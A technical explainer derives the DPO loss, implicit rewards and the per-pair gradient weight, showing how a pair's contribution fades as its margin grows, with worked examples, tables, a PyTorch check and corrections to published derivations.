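# How the DPO loss weights preference pairs, and how learning on a pair fades as its margin grows

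## What DPO trains: preference pairs, the reference model and the implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge preferred, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO replaces both stages with one loss function. Developers still use it, and in *Lecture 6* of his 2026 course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, among the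 models trained with it.

A sample DPO training log in walkinglabs' *Training Metrics*, a page from an online course, shows the loss falling from 0.6821 at step 5 to 0.2103 at step 45, while the average "reward margin" between the two responses in each pair grows from 0.0312 to 1.5632. People usually take such a log to mean that the model is still learning from these pairs. The March 2026 edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source implementation, states that a rising margin "indicates that the model is improving".

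DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by a weight that shrinks as the pair's margin grows, so a large margin can mean that the pair has nearly stopped contributing to training. A growing margin also doesn't guarantee that the preferred response has become more probable. Lambert points to a training run of a small Olmo model in which the margin widened while the probability of the preferred responses could still drift down.

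### Pairs, log-probabilities and the reference model

The response the judge preferred is the chosen response, $y_w$ (for "winning"), and the other is the rejected response, $y_l$ (for "losing"). Both answer the same prompt $x$. In an example from the August 2026 edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue." and the rejected response is "green."

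The judge may be a person, as in the set of 170,000 Anthropic dialogues that Rafailov and colleagues used, but today it is more often another language model. Some developers don't have individual pairs judged at all. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, according to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a large model wrote the chosen responses and a much smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected ones. A standard pair records which response won but not by how much, so any difference in how DPO treats two pairs has to come from the probabilities that the models give to the responses.

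A language model produces a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

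Here $\pi$ stands for the model, which this literature calls a policy. Log-probabilities computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −139 nats. Small changes add up across tokens, so if training raises each token's probability by 5 percent, from 0.5 to 0.525, the response's log-probability rises by almost 10 nats.

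A raw log-probability is a poor score for a response because longer responses nearly always have lower log-probabilities, whatever their quality. DPO therefore scores a response by how far its log-probability has moved from a fixed baseline. That baseline is the response's log-probability under the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which stays frozen during training. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) notes that the reference model is typically the model the developer wants to fine-tune, and Hugging Face's trainer defaults to that choice.

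Rafailov and colleagues used a reference model that had already been trained on example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Where no such model existed, they made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. Since the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once, before training, and store them. According to Lambert, this cuts peak memory by about half.

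The rest of the derivation uses a made-up pair. The reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 nats and the rejected one −90, perhaps because the chosen one is longer. After some training, the policy gives them −118 and −96, so the chosen response has gained 2 nats relative to the reference model and the rejected one has lost 6.

### From rewards to a probability of preference

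DPO gets from such shifts to a loss through a model of how judges choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings, gives every item a score and makes the chance that one item beats another depend on their scores alone. For two responses with rewards $r(x, y_1)$ and $r(x, y_2)$ it reads

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

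where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At $z = 0$ it equals one half, at $z = 1$ about 0.73 and at $z = 4$ about 0.98. Equal rewards thus mean an even chance, and a lead of one unit means that the better response wins about 73 times in 100.

The formula uses only the difference in rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change any prediction. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

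In ordinary RLHF, developers fit a reward model by making the observed preferences as probable as possible under this formula. They then look for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second term penalizes the policy for departing from the reference model, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this departure. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, and it is zero only when the two models agree. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing strange text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

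This objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by $-\beta$ and collecting terms turns the maximization into the minimization of a KL divergence between $\pi$ and a reweighted copy of the reference, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is smallest where the two coincide, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

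Each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, the odds of the first over the second are multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, when $\beta = 0.1$, and by about 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$.

The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and there are far too many to enumerate, which had made the formula hard to use directly.

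Rafailov and colleagues got around the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels when we subtract the reward of one response from that of another to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on this difference, so the probability of a preference now contains only quantities that a computer can evaluate.

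### The implicit reward and the loss

The last step puts the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum. What remains of the reward for a single response is its implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the change in the response's log-probability from the reference model to the model being trained, so DPO needs no separate network to compute it. It is positive if the response has become more probable and negative if it has become less probable.

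Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. Because that constant is arbitrary, implicit rewards can be compared within a prompt but not across prompts. A chosen response with an implicit reward of 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a chosen response with an implicit reward of 1 on another.

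Two quantities now describe the state of a pair. The log-ratio gap $h$ is the movement of the chosen response minus the movement of the rejected one, in nats:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The margin $m$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards, which is the same gap after scaling: $m = \beta h$. According to the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the preference that the judge actually expressed is $\sigma(m)$. DPO minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

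$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

This is the loss of an ordinary binary classifier with $m$ as its score. It falls steadily as $m$ rises and approaches zero without reaching it. If 100 judges compared the same two responses and 75 of them picked the first, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of $\log 3$, about 1.1, where the predicted probability of picking the first is 75 percent. Most datasets hold a single verdict for each pair, so no finite margin minimizes the loss on that pair alone. Other pairs, the limits of the model and the end of training limit how large the margin gets.

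For the example pair, $h = 2 - (-6) = 8$ nats. The table lists the other quantities for $\beta = 0.1$, along with the name under which Hugging Face's trainer logs each one. This value of $\beta$ is the default in that trainer and in most of the original experiments.

| Quantity | Value for the example pair | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward of the chosen response | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | rewards/chosen |
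| Implicit reward of the rejected response | 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6 | rewards/rejected |
| Log-ratio gap $h$ | 8 nats | none; divide rewards/margins by $\beta$ |
| Margin $m$ | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 | rewards/margins |
| Loss | −log σ(0.8) = 0.37 | loss |

The logged figures are averages over many pairs, so individual pairs may differ widely from them. The margin is also a poor guide to which response the policy itself ranks higher. In the example, the dispreferred response is still far more probable under the policy (−96 nats, against −118 for the preferred one), yet the margin is positive because the gap is smaller than it was under the reference model.

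Papers and manuals call both $h$ and $m$ "the margin", so the two are easy to confuse. Hugging Face describes DPO as widening "the margin" between log-likelihoods relative to the reference, which is $h$, but logs a "reward margin", which is $m$. In the loss code that Lambert reproduces, $h$ is stored in a variable named "logits", and $\beta$ enters only on the next line.

The difference matters when two runs use different values of $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues raised it to 0.5 for their experiment on summarizing Reddit posts. At that setting, the example pair would have a margin of 4 instead of 0.8 and a loss of 0.018 instead of 0.37, with the same probabilities. Readers therefore need to know $\beta$ to work out from a reported margin how far the model has moved.

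Dividing a margin by $\beta$ gives the gap in nats. The script behind the walkinglabs sample used $\beta = 0.1$, so its average margin of 1.5632 at step 45 corresponds to a gap of 15.6 nats. For a single pair, that gap would mean that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one were about six million times higher than under the reference model. In responses of a few hundred tokens, a small change in log-probability at each token is enough to produce a gap of this size.

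Much larger values also occur. In the forum thread *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user reported chosen rewards that had risen to 15 and rejected rewards that had fallen to −35, a margin of 50. If the run used the default $\beta$, the gap was 500 nats.

### The common starting point

When the reference model is a copy of the model that training starts from, both give every response the same probability at the first step. Every implicit reward is therefore zero, and every pair has $h = 0$ and $m = 0$. The predicted probability of the judge's choice is one half, so the loss is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2} = \log 2$, or about 0.693, for any dataset and any $\beta$.

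The first logged loss is a useful check on a new run. It should be close to 0.693, though perhaps slightly below, because Hugging Face's trainer by default logs an average over ten steps. Rafailov and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually from zero over the first 150 steps, and with such a schedule the loss stays near its starting value for a while.

A first loss value well away from 0.693 suggests either that the reference model is not the starting model, which may be deliberate, or that something makes the two models compute different probabilities for the same text. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would cause such a difference, and Hugging Face's trainer disables it by default.

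The share of pairs with a positive margin, which the trainer logs as rewards/accuracies, is not meaningful at this point. Every margin is zero apart from rounding errors, and a zero margin does not count as a win for the chosen response.

Every pair starts at a margin of zero, whichever response the reference model favours and however strongly. In the example, the reference favoured the rejected response by 30 nats. A pair where it favoured the chosen response by 30 nats would start with the same loss and receive the same gradient weight, one half, on the first step.

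## Deriving the gradient weight of a single pair

The starting weight of one half comes from the derivative of the loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ in small steps against the gradient, the vector of the loss's derivatives with respect to each parameter. A pair's loss depends on the parameters only through the margin $m$, so by the chain rule its gradient is the product of a single number, which is how fast the loss changes with the margin, and a vector, which is how fast the margin changes with each parameter.

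### From the loss to the weight

Two properties of the sigmoid make the first factor easy to find. Its derivative is $\sigma'(m) = \sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, and $1-\sigma(m)$ equals $\sigma(-m)$. Differentiating the logarithm puts $\sigma(m)$ in the denominator, where it cancels against the same term in the numerator:

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big] = -\frac{\sigma'(m)}{\sigma(m)} = -\frac{\sigma(m)\,(1-\sigma(m))}{\sigma(m)} = -(1-\sigma(m)) = -\sigma(-m)$$

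The derivative is negative, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. The derivative's size, $\sigma(-m)$, is the gradient weight. Since $\sigma(m)$ is the predicted probability of the judge's verdict, the weight is the predicted probability of the opposite verdict.

For the second factor, it helps to write the margin with the policy's terms and the reference model's terms apart:

$$m = \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] - \beta\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

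The reference model is frozen, so the second bracket is a constant and its derivative is zero. Only the policy's terms remain:

$$\nabla_\theta m = \beta\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Multiplying the two factors gives the gradient for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{loss} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

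Rafailov and colleagues give the same formula in their paper's main text, but they average it over the dataset and write $-m$ as the implicit reward of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one. A training step subtracts the gradient, so it moves the parameters in the direction of the bracketed term, which raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's.

For the example pair, the margin of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.31 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, a gradient coefficient of 0.031. Raising the chosen response's log-probability by 0.1 nats would therefore lower the loss by about 0.003, and raising the rejected response's log-probability by the same amount would increase the loss by about as much. Because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the same coefficient applies to each token, whether or not that token influenced the judge's verdict.

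### What the reference model still controls

The reference model doesn't affect the direction of the update, but it still affects the weight through $m$. Suppose a different reference model had given the example pair log-probabilities of −110 and −100 instead of −120 and −90. The policy's log-probabilities of −118 and −96 would then be 8 nats lower than the reference model's for the chosen response and 4 nats higher for the rejected one. The margin would be −1.2 and the weight 0.77. With the same policy, the update would have the same direction but be two and a half times as large.

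*Pre-DPO* (2025) describes the reference model as a "data weight adjuster" for this reason, and proposes a training method based on the idea. A developer first trains a model with DPO or with a variant that has no reference. The developer then trains the original model again with DPO, using the finished model as the reference. The policy and the reference already differ at the start of this second run, so the pairs no longer all start with a weight of one half. If $\beta$ is unchanged, a pair whose margin reached 2 in a first run with DPO starts the second at −2, with a weight of 0.88. The pairs with the largest margins after the first run therefore have the largest weights at the start of the second.

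With the usual reference model, the weights are equal only on the first step. When Lambert writes that DPO "treats every pair of preference data with equal weight", he is referring to the labels, which don't record how clear a win was. The gradient weight doesn't supply that information either.

### Why beta appears twice

The gradient coefficient in terms of the log-ratio gap $h$ is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. The inner $\beta$ comes from the definition of the margin, $m = \beta h$, so one unit of margin corresponds to $1/\beta$ nats of gap. The outer $\beta$ comes from the chain rule, because each additional nat of gap raises the margin by $\beta$.

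The inner $\beta$ determines how quickly a pair's weight falls as its gap widens, and so how the weights of different pairs compare. The outer $\beta$ multiplies every pair's gradient by the same number, as a change in the learning rate would. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) interprets the inner $\beta$ as the inverse of the noise in the judges' choices. When the noise is greater, $\beta$ is smaller, and the model needs a wider gap to predict a verdict with confidence. Kruzhilov also shows that the outer factor appears whenever the loss is the negative logarithm of a cumulative probability curve evaluated at $\beta h$, not only when that curve is the sigmoid.

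At the first training step, $h = 0$, so the weight is one half for any $\beta$ and the coefficient is $\beta/2$. Any difference in gradient between runs that vary only $\beta$ must therefore come from the outer factor. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset with four values of $\beta$ between 0.0005 and 0.01, using plain gradient descent. The average size of a gradient entry at the first logged step was $4.12 \times 10^{-6}$ at $\beta = 0.0005$ and $8.37 \times 10^{-6}$ at $\beta = 0.001$, so doubling $\beta$ roughly doubled the gradient. Across all four values, the ratio of gradient size to $\beta$ stayed constant to within about 2 percent. These values are far below the common default of 0.1, but the proportionality at $h = 0$ holds exactly for any $\beta$.

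This effect is hard to see in many training runs. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, so a factor common to all gradients largely cancels. Kruzhilov found that such optimizers partly mask the outer $\beta$, though its effect becomes visible again when $\beta$ is very small. The inner $\beta$ does not cancel because it changes the weights of pairs relative to one another.

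### The weight at its limits

The weight can be written as $\sigma(-m) = 1/(1+e^{m})$. When the implicit reward ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one, the margin is strongly negative, so $e^m$ is close to zero and the weight is close to 1. The weight can't exceed 1, so the coefficient on the gradients of the two log-probabilities can't exceed $\beta$. This coefficient is only slightly larger for a pair at a margin of −20 than for a pair at −5.

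At a margin of zero, the weight is one half. For a large positive margin, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the weight is approximately $e^{-m}$ and each further unit of margin divides it by about 2.7. In exact arithmetic the weight never reaches zero, so every pair keeps contributing.

The loss behaves in the same way on that side. Written out, it is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is also close to $e^{-m}$ when the margin is large. For any single pair, the exact relation is

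$$\text{weight} = 1 - e^{-\text{loss}}$$

The example pair has a loss of 0.37, and $1 - e^{-0.37}$ equals its weight of 0.31. We can therefore compute a pair's weight from its loss alone, without knowing $\beta$.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that DPO weights each example by how much higher the implicit reward is for the dispreferred response than for the preferred one. The weight increases with this difference, but not in proportion to it. It levels off for the worst errors, and a pair that has only just come into the right order still has almost half the maximum weight.

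### The weight and the size of the gradient

The gradient coefficient is only part of what determines how far a pair moves the parameters. The length, or norm, of the pair's whole gradient is

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, \text{loss}\| = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\|$$

and the last factor depends on the texts of the two responses. The gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum of one vector per token, so it tends to be larger for long responses. What the two responses share cancels in the subtraction. If both open with the same 150 tokens, those tokens have identical contexts and identical gradients, and they contribute exactly nothing. Two identical responses would give a gradient of zero at any weight.

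A pair with a small weight can therefore move the model more than a pair with a large weight. Suppose two pairs have weights of 0.1 and 0.5 at the same $\beta$. If the difference between the two response gradients is ten times as long for the first pair as for the second, the first pair has twice the effect.

The direction of that difference matters as well as its length. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) approximates DPO by giving each response a fixed feature vector, the gradient of its log-probability at the start of training. Each pair then pushes the model along the difference between its two vectors, with a weight that falls as the pair's margin grows. In the paper's example, a correct program returns the maximum of a list. A rejected program that returns the minimum differs from it in the main operation, while one that returns the maximum, but never less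 than zero, differs only in the faulty lower bound.

They also varied the source of the rejected responses while keeping the prompts, chosen responses and training budget fixed. For a 14-billion-parameter model learning to write code, success on held-out problems rose from 59.73 to 63.28 percent as the share of rejected responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model increased from 0 to 100 percent. The rest came from the original 14-billion-parameter model. Every pair in this setup starts with the same weight, so the first updates could differ only through the response gradients. Later the margins may also grow at different rates, so the difference in final scores can't be attributed to the response gradients alone.

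Training software usually logs one gradient norm per batch. This is the norm of the average gradient, so gradients from different pairs partly cancel when they point in different directions. Kruzhilov notes that it indicates a scale for the batch rather than the gradient of a typical pair. A falling gradient norm is therefore weak evidence that the pairs' weights have fallen. The margins or losses of individual pairs are more direct evidence.

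### Checking a hand calculation by automatic differentiation

Libraries such as PyTorch calculate gradients by applying the chain rule to each operation in a program, which is called automatic differentiation. It offers an independent check of the formula, and the check needs no language model. The following code treats the two log-probabilities of the example pair as the only adjustable numbers:

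```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

beta = 0.1
pi_w = torch.tensor(-118.0, dtype=torch.float64, requires_grad=True)
pi_l = torch.tensor(-96.0, dtype=torch.float64, requires_grad=True)
ref_w, ref_l = -120.0, -90.0

m = beta * ((pi_w - pi_l) - (ref_w - ref_l))
loss = -F.logsigmoid(m)
loss.backward()

print(m.item(), loss.item())               # 0.8 and 0.3711
print(pi_w.grad.item(), pi_l.grad.item())  # -0.0310 and 0.0310
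print(beta * torch.sigmoid(-m).item())     # 0.0310
```

The formula gives two gradients that are equal in size and opposite in sign, and their size matches the last line. The comments give the expected values. A useful test needs a nonzero margin, because $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$ are both one half at $m = 0$ and a sign error would go unnoticed.

The same comparison works on a real model. With dropout switched off, a developer can calculate the gradient of the loss for one pair and the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Dividing the first by the second, entry by entry, should give $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ for every parameter whose gradient is not close to zero. Low-precision number formats will make the match less exact.

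The loss function that Rafailov and colleagues published calls `detach()` on the rewards it returns, which excludes them from differentiation. They can still be used to calculate the weight, but the gradient has to be computed from the returned losses. The code also uses the combined function `logsigmoid` rather than taking the logarithm of a sigmoid. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 above a margin of about 17, so taking the two steps separately would give a loss and a gradient of exactly zero. `logsigmoid` keeps the tiny correct values.

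### Two errors in print

Two published derivations conflict with this one. One is in Appendix A.4 of the original DPO paper, where Rafailov and colleagues start from a loss with the rejected response's term first inside the sigmoid, $-\log\sigma(-m)$. Minimizing that loss would train the model towards the rejected responses. The last line of the appendix has the right direction for the update but gives the weight as $\sigma(m)$. Rafailov and colleagues write that substituting the implicit rewards turns this into the formula in the main text, but the substitution leaves the sign inside the sigmoid reversed.

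The main text and the loss code in the paper's Appendix B are correct, so the slip does not affect models trained with that code. Lambert repeats the derivation with the chosen response first and gets the right sign. Someone who hand-coded the gradient from the appendix derivation would reverse DPO's weighting, and a pair's coefficient would rise towards $\beta$ as the model learned the pair, instead of falling to zero.

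The other error concerns the claim that DPO's gradients fade. In *Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization*, Wang (2026) proposes an alternative training method (GOPO) whose gradients are meant not to fade, and for comparison gives the size of DPO's gradient as $\beta\,\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$. This expression uses the derivative of the sigmoid but omits the division by $\sigma(m)$ that comes from the logarithm. Apart from the power of $\beta$, it is the loss's curvature, or second derivative. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang gives the same expression with $\beta^2$ in place of $\beta$ and calls it the curvature.

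The table compares the three expressions, leaving out the factor of $\beta$ in front.

| Margin $m$ | Correct weight, $\sigma(-m)$ | Reversed sign, $\sigma(m)$ | Curvature, $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

At a large positive margin, the curvature almost equals the correct weight, so Wang is right that the gradient decays exponentially for pairs the model already orders well. The statement fails for misordered pairs, where the loss is nearly a straight line, with almost no curvature but a slope close to its maximum. Wang concludes that the gradient vanishes as the margin grows in either direction and never exceeds $\beta/4$, but it approaches $\beta$ for badly misordered pairs. The paper's experiments do not test the claim, because they compare GOPO with four reinforcement-learning methods and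 include no DPO run.

### What happened without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues write that the weight matters in practice because a "naïve version" of the method without it can make the language model degenerate. Their evidence is unlikelihood training, a baseline that maximizes the log-probability of the chosen response and minimizes that of the rejected one, with an optional coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on the rejected response's term. At $\alpha = 1$, its gradient for each pair has the same direction as DPO's but a constant coefficient of 1.

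Such training may go wrong because a log-probability has no lower limit. The objective can keep improving as the rejected response becomes less probable, and the push in that direction stays equally strong throughout training. DPO's loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, but its push gradually fades. Rafailov and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to unconstrained minimization of the rejected response's likelihood.

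The published evidence for the failure consists of two sample summaries of Reddit posts, both of which soon start repeating the word "when" dozens of times. Neither has a reported value of $\alpha$, win rate or other score. Rafailov and colleagues left the baseline out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless. They included it in their simplest task, writing positive film reviews, where they tried four values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 1.

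The two methods in this comparison also differ in more than the weight. Unlikelihood training has no reference model and no $\beta$, and for $\alpha$ below 1 its update has a different direction. Even at $\alpha = 1$, its coefficient starts at 1, while DPO's starts at 0.25 with the $\beta$ of 0.5 that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization. Their optimizer, RMSprop, rescales gradients much as AdamW does and would offset most of this difference in size, but not the differences in how the methods weight pairs relative to one another later in training. The result dates from 2023, and the largest models in the paper had 6 billion parameters.

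Kruzhilov treats nearly the same objective more favourably. Subtracting the constant $\log 2$ from the DPO loss, dividing by $\beta$ and letting $\beta$ shrink to zero leaves $-h/2$. This is unlikelihood training at $\alpha = 1$, apart from a factor of one half and a constant from the reference model. Kruzhilov calls this limit "useful but less regularized" and does not recommend it as a general replacement for DPO. A cleaner test of the weight would be to run DPO twice with the same data, optimizer and starting gradient size, holding the weight at one half throughout the second run.

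## Calculating the margin at which a pair stops contributing

The gradient weight never reaches zero, so no pair stops contributing entirely. But we can calculate the margin at which a pair's weight has fallen to a given fraction of its starting value of one half. A tenth of the starting weight, reached at a margin of 2.9, is a convenient threshold for treating a pair as nearly finished. The threshold is arbitrary, but halving it would raise the required margin only to 3.7.

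### The weight at each margin

| Margin $m$ | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Share of starting weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 191% | 3.05 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 176% | 2.13 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 146% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 100% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 54% | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 24% | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 9.5% | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 3.6% | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 1.3% | 0.0067 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.5% | 0.0025 |
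| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.2% | 0.0009 |

The weight falls fastest around a margin of zero. Cai and colleagues give its slope as $-\sigma(-m)\sigma(m)$, which is −0.25 at a margin of zero and −0.045 at a margin of 3. The proportional drop, however, is larger at higher margins. Increasing the margin from 0 to 1 removes 46 percent of the weight, and increasing it from 3 to 4 removes 62 percent of the weight left at 3.

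For margins of 3 or more, $e^{-m}$ approximates the weight accurately enough for mental arithmetic. It is 5 percent too high at a margin of 3, but 37 percent too high at a margin of 1. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use it as an upper bound on the weight in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*.

To find the margin at which a fraction $f$ of the starting weight remains, we set the weight equal to $f/2$ and solve for $m$:

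$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = \frac{f}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \log\left(\frac{2}{f} - 1\right)$$

The weight is half its starting value at $m = \log 3 = 1.10$, a tenth at $\log 19 = 2.94$ and a hundredth at $\log 199 = 5.29$. Each further tenfold drop takes another 2.3 units of margin. The numbers inside the logarithms are the odds of the judge's verdict under the Bradley-Terry model, so a pair has a tenth of its starting weight when the predicted probability of that verdict is 95 percent.

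Whether such a weight is negligible depends on the other pairs in the batch. Suppose 31 of the 32 pairs in a batch have margins of 2.94 and weights of 0.05, while the last has a margin of −2.94 and a weight of 0.95. That one pair supplies 38 percent of the batch's total weight. It could be a hard example worth learning or a labelling mistake that contradicts what the model has learned from the other pairs. If all 32 pairs had weights of 0.05, each would supply an equal share, and an optimizer such as AdamW would offset part of the overall fall in gradient size.

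### From margins to nats

The thresholds in units of margin are the same for every $\beta$. Dividing them by $\beta$ gives the log-ratio gap $h$ in nats.

| Weight relative to its start | Margin $m$ | Gap at $\beta = 0.01$ | Gap at $\beta = 0.1$ | Gap at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.10 | 110 nats | 11 nats | 2.2 nats |
| One tenth | 2.94 | 294 nats | 29 nats | 5.9 nats |
| One hundredth | 5.29 | 529 nats | 53 nats | 10.6 nats |

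A gap of 29 nats is a sum over all the tokens of two responses, so the change per token is small. If both responses have 200 tokens and contribute equally to the gap, the chosen response gains 14.7 nats and the rejected one loses 14.7, or 0.074 nats per token. A token's probability would then rise from 0.50 to about 0.54 in the chosen response and fall from 0.50 to about 0.46 in the rejected one. If the whole gap came from the rejected response, each of its tokens would lose 0.147 nats, or about 14 percent of its probability.

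Longer responses need even smaller shifts per token. With 1,000 tokens in each response, a shift of 0.015 nats per token, or 1.5 percent, reduces the weight to a tenth of its initial value. The same shift is enough for 200-token responses at $\beta = 0.5$.

At $\beta = 0.01$ the movement usually can't be shared equally. An equal split of 294 nats over 400 tokens would make each token in the chosen response about twice as probable, which is impossible for any token whose probability is already above one half. The log-probability of a response can't rise above zero, so a chosen response that starts at −120 nats can gain at most 120. At least 174 of the 294 nats would then have to come from a fall in the rejected response's log-probability.

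### One pair in full

Consider a pair for which the reference model gives the chosen response −120 nats and the rejected one −110. After some training, the policy gives them −118 and −125. The chosen response has gained 2 nats and the rejected one has lost 15, so

$$h = 2 - (-15) = 17 \text{ nats}, \qquad m = 0.1 \times 17 = 1.7, \qquad \sigma(-1.7) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.7}} = 0.154$$

The pair has 31 percent of its starting weight left, with a gradient coefficient of 0.0154 and a loss of 0.168. The weight would fall to a tenth of its starting value if the gap widened by another 12 nats. The rejected response accounts for almost all of the movement so far, but the weight would be the same if the chosen response had gained 15 nats and the rejected one had lost 2.

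Training has also reversed the ranking of the two responses. The rejected response's log-probability was 10 nats higher than the chosen one's under the reference model, and is 7 nats lower under the policy.

### Two meanings of winning

Now suppose the reference model had favoured the rejected response by 40 nats instead of 10, and training had changed both responses' log-probabilities by the same amounts as before.

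| | Reference favours the rejected response by 10 nats | Reference favours the rejected response by 40 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | −120, −110 | −120, −80 |
| Policy log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | −118, −125 | −118, −95 |
| Log-ratio gap $h$ | 17 nats | 17 nats |
| Margin $m$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gradient weight | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Response the policy finds likelier | chosen, by 7 nats | rejected, by 23 nats |

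The gap, margin and weight are the same with both reference models because they depend only on how far the two responses' log-probabilities have moved from their reference values. With the second reference model, however, the policy still gives the rejected response almost ten billion times the probability of the chosen one.

The chosen response can "win" in two senses, each with its own accuracy measure. Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, meaning that the chosen response has gained on the rejected one relative to the reference model. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen response the higher probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* and consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because developers sample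 text from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference model.

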